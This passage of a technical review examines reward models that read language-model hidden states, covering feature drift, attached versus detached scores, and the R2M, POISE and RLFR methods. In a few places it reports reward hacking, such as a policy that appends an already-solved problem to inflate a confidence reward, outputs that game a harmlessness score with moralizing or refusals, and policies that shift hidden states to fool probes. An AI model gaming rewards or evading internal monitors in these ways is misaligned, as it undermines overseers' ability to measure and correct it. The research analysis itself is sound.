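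The limit applies to both attached and detached scores, but attached scores are more likely to come near it. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a movement in a random direction typically has only 1/64 of its length along any given w, so a random movement of 0.7 would change the score by about 0.01. Real drift isn't random, and it may well be greater in directions related to reward. Still, the gradient of an attached score points in the direction in which a given movement of the features changes the score most.

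The second term also tends to be less noisy. As Schulman and colleagues explain, the first term needs only the value of each score, while the second uses its derivative. In the first term, a single number represents the quality of perhaps hundreds of tokens, so it takes many samples to work out which choices raised the score. The derivative shows directly how each weight affects the score of each answer. When an attached score can rise in both ways, changing the states may therefore be the faster way to raise it.

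An attached score may still improve the model's behavior, because the weights that compute the hidden states also determine the words. Pushing the model towards states that represent honesty, for example, could make its answers more honest. Libon and colleagues hope for this effect, because a model might learn to look well-behaved in its outputs without having the intended internal dispositions. Whether the behavior improves depends on how closely the head's direction is tied to it, which the second term doesn't measure. In experiments by Fel and colleagues, attached scores changed behavior but also made the original probes much less accurate.

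### Why the KL penalty doesn't have this problem

The KL penalty also depends on the policy's weights twice. It is an average over the policy's responses, and the quantity it averages, log π(y) − log π_ref(y), contains the policy's own probability. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, split its gradient into the same two parts. For this plain estimate, the second part is

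average of ∇log π(y) = sum of ∇π(y) = 0

It is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. If some responses become more probable, others must become less probable. Reward scores have no such constraint, so a change in the hidden states can raise the score of every response at once.

Tang and Munos found open-source projects and papers that differentiate an estimate of the KL divergence as if it were an ordinary loss, which gives only the second part of the gradient. With the plain estimate, this penalty adds noise and on average doesn't restrain the policy. In a small test, the divergence grew. With a reward score, the second part isn't zero, so the same shortcut would train the policy to change its hidden states and leave out the term that makes better answers more probable.

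### What remains after detaching the score

Detaching the score removes the second term from the update, but the hidden states still drift. The same move from (0.2, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.5) could happen by accident, but no gradient is directed toward it.

A detached score on moving features also means that training maximizes a different function at each step. Each update improves the expected score as the head would compute it with the current states, but by the next step those states have changed. The average score can therefore fall even though each update was correct for its own step, or rise without any improvement in the answers.

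The greater danger is that the head scores the new states incorrectly. Suppose a head with weights (1, 0) was fitted when a good answer had the state (0.9, 0.2) and a bad one had (0.2, 0.5). Training then moves these states to (0.5, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.1). The head now gives the good answer 0.5 and the bad one 0.6, so the ranking has reversed. The second feature still clearly separates the two answers, but it has zero weight in the head.

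*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes fitted to a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 more steps. An affine map, which can rotate, stretch and shift the hidden states, restored the probes in all nine cases without new labels. The states therefore still contained the information, but in a form the old probes couldn't read.

Reinforcement learning may change the states less. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model through 13 checkpoints of training on mathematics. They trained one sparse autoencoder per layer on states from all the checkpoints, so that each direction in its dictionary kept the same meaning across them. They measured the states at the last token of the prompt, where the text is the same for every checkpoint.

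The drift was small and gradual, and most of it occurred in about ten directions. It was larger in late layers. The biggest change in average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. About 86% of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps. Reward heads usually read late layers, so they see the largest changes, most of which can happen early in training. Activations on particular texts can also change a lot even when the average changes little.

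### When drift cancels within a group

Most of the training methods discussed here compare each answer with others to the same prompt. In the version that Huang and colleagues use, the reward that enters the update is

A_i = s_i − average score of the other answers

Suppose three answers score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their relative rewards are −0.45, 0 and 0.45. If drift adds 0.7 to every score, the scores become 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5. The relative rewards stay the same, so this drift has no effect on the policy gradient.

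Now let drift add 0.7 to the first score only.

| Answer | Score before | Relative reward before | Score after | Relative reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | −0.45 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.10 |

The update now encourages the worst answer most. It also discourages the second answer, even though that answer's text and score haven't changed.

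If answer i's hidden state moves by d_i, the relative reward from a linear head with weights w changes by w · (d_i − average movement of the others), so only differences in movement matter. If the head reads the prompt-response difference, any drift in the prompt's state also cancels, because all the answers share it. With a multilayer head, equal movements can have unequal effects. For example, a ReLU unit that computes max(0, h − 0.5) gives 0 and 0.1 for states of 0.2 and 0.6. If both states increase by 0.4, it gives 0.1 and 0.5, so the gap between the answers grows from 0.1 to 0.4.

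Even without a group, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the policy gradient on average. The constant contributes itself times the average of ∇log π(y), which is zero for the same reason as in the KL penalty. Schulman and colleagues use this to justify subtracting a baseline, which reduces noise. Comparing answers within a group removes the constant exactly, not just on average.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang et al., 2025) uses a version that subtracts the group's average and then divides by its standard deviation. The division cancels drift that multiplies all scores by the same factor. Without it, doubling every score would have the same effect as halving the KL penalty. But the division can also magnify uneven drift. If several answers deserve the same score and drift separates them by 0.01, dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns that gap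 into a full-sized difference in reward.

Du and colleagues' results suggest that drift is often uneven. The features that grew stronger mostly represented arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps. Features for the objects and units in a problem became weaker. If a reward head gives weight to the features that grew stronger, drift could raise the score of an answer laid out in numbered steps more than that of an equally good answer in plain prose. Their experiment had no reward head, so the size of this effect is unknown.

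The cancellation applies to the first term of the gradient. If the score is attached and the update treats the group average as a constant, the second term still pushes the policy toward changes that raise all scores equally. If gradients also pass through the average, the second terms sum to zero in the first update on each batch, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. Two programs that both attach the score can therefore train the policy quite differently.

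### What a frozen reader can still get wrong

A reward model that reads frozen features always gives the same text the same score, and some of those scores are wrong. The first term of the gradient makes high-scoring texts more probable, even when their scores are too high.

Suppose the reference model writes a certain kind of bad answer once in 1,000 responses, and the frozen reader gives it a reward of 3, while ordinary answers get 1. About ten responses in a training set of 10,000 would contain it, so the error would hardly affect the reader's measured accuracy. The formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the bad answer by e^(2/β). Even though the reader's hidden states stay fixed, the optimal policy's rate of bad answers rises from less than 1% with β = 1 to 96% with β = 0.2.

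*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimization to distribution shift. Its analysis shows that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data. This can happen, for example, when the reward model is too simple to match people's preferences everywhere. More data of the same kind then makes the reward model as accurate as possible on the initial model's answers, but less accurate on answers that only the later policy writes.

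Fel and colleagues trained against a harmfulness score read from a frozen copy of the model. After extended training, the answers became long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which were scored as harmless. A head reading the policy's own states wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, since the new answers would still have been unlike the ones it was trained on.

### Stable scores or current information

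The best argument for frozen features is that the average score can rise only if the policy writes different texts, which people can read to check whether they are better. When the features move, the score may rise without any change in the text. Frozen features also make scores repeatable, so developers can investigate a strange result weeks later.

Chu gives three reasons for reading a frozen copy of the reference model: the head's inputs stay stable, its training is independent of the policy's, and developers avoid extracting new features from the policy at every step. The third reason is weak, because the frozen copy also has to process every new answer. To support the first, Chu reports that the head's output had a variance of 0.002 over 1,000 training steps with the frozen copy and 0.087 with the policy's features. A fixed head reading frozen features should give the same output for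 the same text, so the measured variance probably includes changes in the answers. The measurement also comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model.

Prasad and colleagues also use frozen features for their rewards, but they note that the same probes can run on the trained policy afterwards because the two models share a starting point. They use the probes this way to pick the best of several corrections, so drift evidently doesn't always make a head useless.

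The case for using the policy's own features is that they contain information a frozen model's features cannot. A frozen model's states depend only on the text, while the policy's states also depend on its current weights, so they can show how the policy has changed. Huang and colleagues argue that this lets a reward model keep up with the policy. But a head can use this information only if it was trained on states from different stages of the policy's training, which is why their system keeps updating the head.

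How much this information is worth depends on what the reward is meant to measure. People who compare two answers see only the text, so the right score for a text is the same whichever policy wrote it, and the policy's states can help only by improving the estimate of that score. For honesty, the right score can depend on which policy wrote the text. Libon and colleagues test whether an answer given under pressure contradicts what the model says it believes. Two models could write the same false sentence, one by mistake and the other as a lie. A frozen copy would compute the same features for both, while the policies' own states might differ.

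Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that a moving score can also be harder to exploit. They reward the model for confidence in its own answer. When a fixed copy of the initial model computed this confidence, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append a second, already solved problem, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed. When the current policy computed it, training remained stable, provided that the score was detached. However, the result doesn't carry over directly to reward heads on hidden states, because confidence is computed from the next-token probabilities by a fixed formula, with no fitted head that drift could make outdated.

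## Does a reward model improve when it reads the current policy's states?

R2M, the main system in which a reward model reads the current policy's states, improved both the reward model's accuracy and the answers of the policy trained on its scores. However, its experiments don't show that these gains depended on using the current policy's states, because none of them fed a frozen model's states through the same trained module. Features that change as the policy trains are less risky in a baseline, a number that training subtracts from the reward to reduce noise, because an error in a baseline doesn't change which answers training favors on average.

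### How R2M scores an answer

Huang and colleagues presented R2M, short for Real-Time Aligned Reward Model, at ICML 2026. They wanted the reward model to keep up with the policy without using new labels or retraining its backbone. In their dialogue experiments, the reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the policies were Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 3B Instruct.

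R2M computes each score in five steps:

1. The policy writes a response, and R2M keeps the policy's last-layer states for the tokens of the prompt and response.
2. The reward model's own backbone reads the same text. Its state at the last token, e, is what the original head would have scored.
3. A cross-attention module compares e with each of the policy's states and combines them into one vector, a, in which the best-matching tokens have the most weight.
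4. R2M mixes the two vectors into ωe + (1 − ω)a.
5. The head turns the mixture into a score.

In step 3, the module multiplies e by a learned matrix to get a query q. It multiplies each policy state h_i by two other matrices to get a key k_i and a value v_i. The weight of token i is proportional to exp(q · k_i / √d), where d is the length of q, 2,048 here. If q · k_i / √d is 0, 0 and 2 for three tokens, the third gets 79% of the weight. A fourth matrix turns the weighted average of the values into the vector a. The matrices also translate between the two models, whose hidden states can differ in length and meaning.

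The mixing weight in step 4 depends on how far training has progressed:

ω(t) = max(½ cos(πt/T) + ½, Ω)

Here t is the current training round and T is the total number of rounds. The weight starts at 1, so the first scores are those of the original reward model. It falls to 0.85 a quarter of the way through training and stops falling at Ω, which is 0.6 for Llama 3 (reached after 44% of training) and 0.7 for Qwen (after 37%). The reward model's own state therefore always has a larger weight than the vector from the policy.

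The score that R2M passes to the policy update is detached.

### Training on its own rankings

After each policy update, R2M trains the cross-attention module and the head, and leaves the reward model's backbone frozen. The policy goes through each batch twice during its update, and R2M takes fresh hidden states from the second pass. This lets the module and head keep adjusting to feature drift without extra passes through the policy.

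Nobody labels the new responses. For each prompt, R2M takes the response with the highest score as the winner and the one with the lowest score as the loser, then minimizes

0.7 × [−log σ(r_high − r_low)] + 0.3 × H

where the first part is the Bradley-Terry loss and H is an entropy term. Because the reward model chose the winner itself, the first part always pushes the gap wider in the direction that the reward model already prefers. Huang and colleagues illustrate overoptimization with a reward model that learned to give high scores to apologies. If an apology comes top of its group with 2.0 and a better answer comes last with 1.0, this loss pushes the apology's score even further ahead.

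Training on its own labels can still help R2M, though it adds no new evidence about what people prefer. The module and head use the same weights for every prompt, so if the top response really is better than the bottom one in most groups, the correct labels can outweigh the wrong ones. Errors should also be rarer between the best and worst of eight responses than between two random ones. And the backbone's state doesn't drift and has the larger weight, so it keeps the rankings stable while the module learns to read the policy's latest states.

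Huang and colleagues added the entropy term because the policy's responses become more alike late in training, and the reward model then gives them nearly equal scores. To compute H, they subtract the group's average score, divide by the standard deviation, convert the results into probabilities with a softmax, and take the entropy. Scores of 0, 0 and 1 have a lower entropy (0.63) than scores of 0, 1 and 2 (0.74), so the term favors groups in which one response stands out. But scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 also have an entropy of 0.74, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. As written, the term doesn't spread out scores that are too close together. Their proof that it does assumes that H reaches its maximum (1.10 for three responses) as the scores converge, which the example of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 contradicts.

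### Results on dialogue and summarization

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judge compares the policy's answers with those of a GPT-4 model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3 trained with RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers in its group.

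| Version | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9 | 22.6 |
| Plain RLOO, fixed reward model | 28.4 | 30.2 |
| Reward model first retrained on labelled pairs | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| Reward head retrained during training, no policy states | 31.0 | 31.8 |
| R2M | 34.5 | 38.2 |
| R2M with noise in place of the policy's states | 25.4 | 26.4 |
| R2M with an untrained module | 24.4 | 27.4 |
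| R2M without the Bradley-Terry loss | 31.5 | 35.7 |
| R2M without the entropy term | 32.3 | 36.2 |

R2M gained 6.1 points over plain RLOO on the length-controlled measure, and its answers were 8% shorter. The gain was also 6.1 points with GRPO, a similar method that divides the relative rewards by the group's standard deviation. With the smaller Qwen policy, R2M gained about 3 points under both methods.

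For summarization, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with the ones in the dataset. R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% with plain RLOO to 81.6%. The two alternatives that had helped in dialogue lowered it, to 66.9% for retraining only the head and 67.3% for retraining the whole reward model beforehand. This reversal is strange, and poorly chosen settings may be part of the reason. If so, R2M's lead over these two alternatives is weaker evidence that R2M works than its lead over plain RLOO.

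Huang and colleagues also tested the reward model on 1,024 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, the dataset that supplied the dialogue prompts. The original reward model ranked 72.3% of them correctly. Adding the policy's states through an untrained module lowered accuracy to 68.3% with the Qwen policy and 69.2% with Llama 3. After training, R2M reached 77.4% and 78.6%, so the states help only when the module has been trained to read them. A gain of 5 to 6 points over the original model is surprisingly large given that R2M received no new labels. But the pairs came from a fixed dataset, so the test doesn't show whether R2M is better at judging the policy's own responses late in training, which is its purpose.

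The method needs little extra memory or run time. Huang and colleagues plot both next to plain RLOO's and call the difference negligible. An estimate for the earlier example batch of 128,000 tokens supports this. The module applies two of its four matrices to every token, which takes about 0.2% of the operations in a pass through an 8-billion-parameter model. Scoring the batch once and then training the module on it takes about four times as many operations, or less than 1% of a pass. Storing the policy's states takes about 1 GB.

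### Would a frozen copy's states have worked as well?

R2M scored 9.1 points higher with the policy's states than with random noise of the same mean and variance, so the states contain useful information. About 3 of those points reflect harm from the noise, which left the policy worse than plain RLOO did. The rest could come from the states' token-by-token representation of the text, from their dependence on the policy's current weights, or both. A frozen copy's states also represent the text token by token. Because the original head reads only one vector per response, adding a second model's states for every token could improve the scores even if that model never changed.

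An experimenter could separate the two explanations by feeding the frozen reference model's states through the same cross-attention module and training it in the same way. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include this control, so they don't show that the gain comes from the states being current. Huang and colleagues write on their conference slides that "frozen feedback degrades performance", but this appears to describe the version with the untrained module, which still read the current policy's states. The control would have needed little extra compute, because the training loop already runs a reference model for the KL penalty.

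The accuracy test does not answer this question either. Each measurement paired the reward model with the policy from the same stage of training, so both had changed by the last measurement. Testing the trained reward model on the initial policy's states would at least have shown whether it had come to depend on states from more recent policies.

Even the observations that motivated R2M come from a fixed model. The comparison of preferred and rejected responses described earlier used Llama 3 8B Instruct as Meta released it. Using the same model, Huang and colleagues also analyzed 300 pairs of texts and found that pairs with more similar hidden states had closer Skywork scores. This is a reason to expect hidden states to be useful for scoring, whether or not the model that produces them is still being trained. It also suggests that the states largely repeat information the reward model already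 has.

Part of the gain doesn't require the policy's states. Retraining only the head on its own rankings achieved 2.6 of the 6.1 points. The version without the Bradley-Terry loss still achieved 3.1 points, although it learned only from the entropy term, which doesn't indicate which answer is better. That gain is hard to attribute to better judgment of answers and may come from sharper differences in reward.

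Larger differences between rewards act like a smaller KL penalty under RLOO, and R2M's policies did move further from the reference model than plain RLOO's. A plain RLOO run with a smaller penalty would have been a useful comparison. But reward scale can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO removes it and R2M helped just as much with GRPO.

Huang and colleagues conclude that R2M lets the policy make larger changes without overoptimization. Their training curves show the learned reward, the loss and the KL divergence, none of which measures quality independently. The win rates show that the trained policies were better, but not whether quality had peaked earlier in training.

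### What the theorem assumes

Huang and colleagues support the design with a theorem about the average error of the scores, measured against the reward that would reflect people's true preferences:

error of the original reward model ≤ C + LΔ

error of R2M ≤ √(1 − γ) C + LΔ

The term LΔ covers distribution shift and is the same for both. The constant C depends on how strongly the head responds to its input. The important quantity is γ, the average cosine similarity between R2M's fused state, which combines the two models' information, and an ideal fused state. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If γ is 0.75, the first term is half as large for R2M.

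The theorem assumes that γ is above zero, which means that the fused states are informative. That is the point in question, and only experiments can settle it. The proof also doesn't account for the original reward model's own hidden state, which surely points partly in the right direction too. The same reasoning applied to that state would give a first term of √(1 − γ′) C, where γ′ is its similarity to the ideal. R2M would then have the smaller upper bound on error only if γ were larger than γ′, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

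The proof also has a gap because a state's direction alone does not determine its score. The vectors (1, 0) and (2, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1, so the first term would be zero, but a head with weights (1, 0) gives them scores of 1 and 2. The bound needs the actual and ideal states to have equal lengths.

None of these quantities depends on when the states were computed. A frozen copy's states with the same γ would have the same bound, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer the current policy's states.

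### Errors in a reward and errors in a baseline

A reward decides which answers training makes more probable. A baseline is an estimate of how much reward the policy usually gets on a prompt. Training subtracts it from the reward, so each sampled answer contributes

(R − b) ∇log π(y)

to the update. The previous section explained why subtracting the same constant from every answer's reward leaves the average update unchanged. An example shows how much this protects training from a bad estimate.

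Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. A is correct and earns a reward of 1, while B is incorrect and earns 0. The policy writes A 60% of the time and B otherwise. A single weight θ controls the choice, with P(A) = σ(θ), so increasing θ makes A more probable. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to θ is 0.4 for A and −0.6 for B.

| Baseline b | Step if the policy writes A | Step if it writes B | Average step | Variance |
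|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.038 |
| 0.6 (the true average reward) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.010 |
| 3 (badly wrong) | −0.80 | 1.80 | 0.24 | 1.622 |

Using the true average reward as the baseline cuts the variance to a quarter of what it is with a baseline of 0. A baseline of 3 multiplies it by more than 40, so learning would be slow and erratic, but the average step would still make the correct answer more probable. If the baseline is 0 and a reward model mistakenly gives B a score of 1.5, the average step becomes 0.24 − 0.36 = −0.12, and training makes the incorrect answer more probable. Taking more samples would not correct this, because it reduces the variance without changing the average step.

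The protection's one condition is that the baseline must not depend on the answer whose reward it is subtracted from. If a probe read each answer's own hidden states and predicted its reward perfectly, R − b would always be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

### POISE: a baseline from the policy's own states

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) builds such a baseline for tasks whose answers a program can check. Its method, POISE, takes its rewards from the program, so no reward depends on a hidden state. The policy writes two independent answers to each prompt. A linear probe predicts the second answer's reward from the first answer's features, and this prediction is the second answer's baseline. The first answer's baseline is predicted from the second answer's features in the same way.

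This arrangement meets the condition, and the probe still reads an answer. One attempt gives information about the other because both respond to the same prompt, and the policy's states during an uncertain attempt at a hard problem differ from those during a confident one.

For Qwen3-4B, the probe reads layer 19. Its input is 5,123 numbers: the average state over the last ten prompt tokens, the average state over the last ten reasoning tokens, and three statistics on the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which measures the policy's uncertainty. Training already runs the forward pass that produces them. The method refits the probe at every step on new and recent answers, with the program's verdicts as targets.

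RLOO with two answers would use the other answer's actual reward as the baseline. If the policy solves a problem 70% of the time, that baseline is either 0 or 1. When both answers are correct, their relative rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. With a predicted baseline of 0.7, each would have a relative reward of 0.3. On this problem, an exact prediction would also halve the variance of R − b, from 0.42 to 0.21.

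Larger groups of answers give a better average, but they use up the computing budget. Choi and colleagues derive the variance of the update for a budget of B answers, with m answers to each prompt:

variance = (V_within + m × V_between) / B

V_within is the variance between answers to the same prompt, and V_between is the variance between prompts. If they are equal, eight answers per prompt give three times as much variance as two answers per prompt, because the batch covers a quarter as many prompts.

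They tested the probe by comparing its predictions with the share of correct answers among eight new attempts at each problem.

| What the probe reads | Average error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.251 | 0.494 |
| Prompt states | 0.234 | 0.569 |
| Average entropy | 0.152 | 0.780 |
| Reasoning states | 0.132 | 0.821 |
| Prompt states, reasoning states and entropy | 0.126 | 0.838 |

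The reasoning states are the best single source, but the average entropy, which is just one number, comes close. In full training runs on mathematics, the hidden states made a clearer difference. Average accuracy over seven competitions rose from 25.8% to 46.3% with a probe that read only entropy, 48.7% with only the reasoning states and 50.1% with all the features. The full method also did better than a version that used only the prompt states and one that broke the condition by predicting each answer's baseline from that answer's own states.

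Choi and colleagues also compared the probe with a critic, a separate model as large as the policy that learns to predict the reward. Over 20 combinations of model and dataset, the probe had lower error in 16 and higher correlation in 18. However, the critic saw only the prompt, which gave the probe an advantage. When the probe used only prompt states, its correlation on mathematics problems was 0.57, while the critic reached 0.68 on problems from the same dataset. A critic that kept learning from the accumulating data of a training run was also slightly more accurate than the probe. The probe comes close to the critic with only a few thousand weights and no second large model.

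Choi and colleagues trained two models to follow instructions and averaged accuracy over two tests. The comparison with RLOO tests the baseline most cleanly, because both methods used the same settings, including two answers per prompt. DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, used eight.

| Method | Qwen3-4B (%) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.7 | 23.2 |
| RLOO, two answers | 58.4 | 34.1 |
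| DAPO, eight answers | 60.8 | 35.3 |
| POISE, two answers | 62.3 | 36.9 |

On competition mathematics, POISE roughly matched DAPO and took about a quarter less time. POISE scored 50.0% to DAPO's 50.8% with the larger model, and 30.3% to 29.6% with the smaller one. DAPO uses computation to generate answers, then discards the prompts whose answers are all correct or all incorrect. On a mixture of six kinds of task, POISE scored slightly higher than PPO, an older method that trains a full critic, by 0.9 points with one policy and 0.6 with another.

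### Why drift does less damage there

POISE refits its probe on verdicts that don't depend on the policy's states, so if drift makes the probe inaccurate, the error shows up on the next batch and refitting can correct it. R2M has no outside check during training, since its labels come from its own scores. The policy can also exploit R2M's errors, because an answer that R2M scores too high becomes more probable. In POISE, an answer's hidden states affect only the other answer's baseline, so the policy gradient doesn't favor answers whose states mislead the probe.

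In the Qwen3-4B run on mixed tasks, the average reward rose from about 0.45 to 0.65 in the first 100 steps, while the probe's average error stayed between 0.28 and 0.33. The average of R − b was slightly negative, so the probe tended to overestimate the reward. A reward head with the same tendency could have favored wrong answers, but the policy still improved here.

The protection is incomplete because POISE uses each batch for several updates and clips overly large changes in token probabilities, both of which make the cancellation only approximate. A very noisy baseline can also ruin training even if it adds no bias, as the example with b = 3 suggests.

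A baseline has more reason than a reward to use the current policy's features, because it estimates the policy's average reward on a prompt, which rises as the policy learns to solve that prompt. But a probe refitted at every step could also track that rise from frozen features. Choi and colleagues varied the features, the layer and the type of probe, but always took the states from the policy, so their ablations don't show how much accuracy a frozen copy would have lost.

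## What has been achieved with rewards read from a frozen copy of the model?

The most developed example is RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards), which Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used to train Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, to retract or correct its own false claims. The complete system left 58% fewer false claims in long answers than the original model, but the trained policy alone accounts for only about 10 of those 58 points. After training, the reward probes gave almost the same results on the policy's own states as on the frozen copy's, although that test was easier to pass than it looks.

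### Four probes and an AI grader

The questions came from Longfact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts that ask for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. Gemma wrote four answers to each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, listed the checkable claims in every answer and looked them up on the web. It checked each claim twice, and Prasad and colleagues kept a verdict only if both checks agreed. Of roughly 5 million claims, 23% were unsupported, or about 15 per answer.

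Next, Prasad and colleagues gave Gemma each unsupported claim again, flagged as a possible error. Gemma generated a decision to maintain, retract or correct the claim and a short continuation to match, which they call an intervention. Gemini graded the retractions and corrections, again with web search. Before training, 69% of Gemma's retractions withdrew the right thing, but only 15% of its corrections fixed the error without adding a new one.

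These verdicts supplied the labels for four probes on Gemma's hidden states.

| Probe | What it predicts | Layers it reads (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | 20 |
| Classification | Whether a claim is false | 20 and 30 |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the actual error | 20 and 30 |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the error and adds no new one | 20 |

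The first two probes find errors, and the last two provide the reward. Their supervision is learned, but it contains no human preferences. Each label applies to a single text, so the probes are ordinary classifiers and don't use the Bradley-Terry model. Prasad and colleagues describe them as having very low expressivity, but the correction probe has about 8 million weights and learned from 489,260 graded corrections.

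On held-out data with the grader's own claim boundaries, the classification probe had an AUC of 0.94, meaning it scored a random false claim higher than a random true one 94% of the time. In actual use, it depends on the localization probe to find the claims. When both probes ran on the trained policy's answers, 88% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 61% of all false claims.

### From a probability to a reward

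At each training step, the policy answers a batch of questions, and a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the answers. The first two probes use the frozen copy's hidden states to flag claims with at least a 70% probability of being false. The policy then writes 32 interventions for each flagged claim, the frozen copy processes those too, and the matching reward probe scores them. Each step uses 1,024 flagged claims and 32,768 interventions.

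The probability isn't the whole reward. The frozen Gemma also acts as a text judge, and an unreadable intervention gets −0.2, while a vague one, or one that maintains the claim, gets 0. Retractions are easier than corrections, so Prasad and colleagues made them worth less:

reward for a retraction = 0.65 × (probability − λ)

The penalty λ starts at zero and rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the valid interventions. When λ is 0.1, a retraction with a probability of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.52, while a specific correction with the same probability gets 0.9.

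At first, the policy mostly took the easier route of retracting false claims instead of correcting them. After 60 steps, it successfully retracted 50% of the false claims the monitor caught and corrected under 3% of them. By step 360, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%, presumably because λ had grown.

Prasad and colleagues ran the probes on a frozen copy so that the policy could not learn to evade them by changing its hidden states. Detaching the score would also have blocked the direct gradient, but the same intervention's score could still have changed during training.

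After 192 steps, the current policy replaced the original Gemma as the reference for the KL penalty, while the probes kept reading the original Gemma's hidden states. A developer who copies this design can't rely on one frozen model for both the penalty and the features throughout the run.

### Where the 58% comes from

The full results give the average number of false claims per answer over three training runs.

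| What Prasad and colleagues counted | False claims per answer | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy, no interventions in the text | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained policy, interventions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 45 |
| The same, after crediting successful interventions | 7.4 | 58 |

The first 10 points are the most interesting for training because the reward graded only interventions. The policy learned to repair flagged claims in a separate context, and its ordinary answers became somewhat more accurate as a side effect. It still made about as many checkable claims per answer (63.4, against 63.6 before), so the improvement didn't come from saying less.

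The next 35 points come from leaving the interventions in the answer while the policy continues to write. An early correction stops later claims from building on the error, and it may also make the model more careful in general. Answers written this way contain 7% fewer claims, which can explain only a small part of the drop.

The last 13 points come from errors that the interventions themselves resolve. For example, the policy wrote that Babe Ruth had won 12 World Series, then corrected the number to seven. Successful interventions correct or retract 3.1 false claims per answer, but the policy also retracts or wrongly changes 0.9 true claims that the monitor flagged by mistake, so the net gain is 2.2 claims per answer.

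Before training, the model maintained 37% of the true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged, and afterwards it maintained almost none. This loss follows from the reward, and freezing the features could not have prevented it. Maintaining a claim always earned zero, and the two reward probes were trained only on interventions on false claims, so nothing in the reward penalized the policy for abandoning a true one.

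Much of the 58% reduction in false claims doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The original Gemma, using the same monitor and inserting its own corrections in the text without that training, reduces false claims by about 31%. The trained policy reaches about 57% with one intervention per flagged claim. The last point or so comes from writing 32 interventions for each claim and picking one, first by a majority vote on whether to correct or retract and then by the probe's score. Training on the frozen-feature reward therefore adds about 25 points, which is still a large effect.

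To test a simpler reward, Prasad and colleagues asked Gemma to write a grade from 1 to 10 for each intervention, and used the grades to choose among 256 interventions from the untrained model. The chosen intervention succeeded for 22% of the correctly flagged claims, compared with 34% when they chose by probe score. They take this as evidence that Gemma's hidden states are better for ranking interventions than its written judgments. They may be right, but the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded examples, while Gemma had no training on these examples before writing its grades. A fairer comparison would have been with Gemma fine-tuned as a reward model on the same labels.

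Two experiments from earlier in the project also favor the probes. When Prasad and colleagues trained a policy on Gemma's written grades, the policy made more false claims than before. Fine-tuning Gemma directly on the data for the correction probe raised the rate of successful corrections by only 2 to 4 points.

### What the reward cost, and what else changed

Computing rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, for 12.4 hours on 128 GPUs. Using Gemini with web search as the reward would have cost an estimated $344,064, which is 90 times as much:

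32,768 interventions × 300 steps × $0.035 per search = $344,064

The estimate is low in that it includes only the search fee, but it leaves out what Prasad and colleagues had already spent on labels. If every labelling request took one paid search at the same price, checking 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, would cost about $35,000, and grading about 659,000 interventions would cost another $23,000. On that basis, the first run cost a little under a fifth as much as using Gemini directly. The 90-fold saving applies to later runs that reuse the probes. Gemini's verdicts are also more accurate than the probes' predictions of them, so a policy might have needed fewer verdicts from Gemini.

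Standard benchmarks changed little. Of the ten that Prasad and colleagues ran, these show the range:

| Benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.2 | 67.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 55.4 | 55.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.3 | 27.3 |

The paper describes the two models as similar on all measures. The small drop on MMLU is probably real, because that benchmark has about 14,000 questions. The MATH scores are weak evidence either way. Google reports 83.8% for the same original model, so the test set-up evidently missed most of its correct answers. In a blind comparison of 999 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained policy's answer 508 times.

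A bigger limitation is that Gemini both produced the probes' labels and graded the final results, with largely the same prompts. If Gemini accepts a certain kind of bad correction, the probes learn to accept it, the policy learns to write it, and the evaluation counts it as a success. In one randomly chosen example, the policy had invented a traffic accident on a particular highway as a cause of severe blood loss, then replaced it with a general remark about internal bleeding and dehydration. Gemini counted the error as fixed, which is defensible but generous. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but give no error rate.

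### Do the probes still work on the policy's own states?

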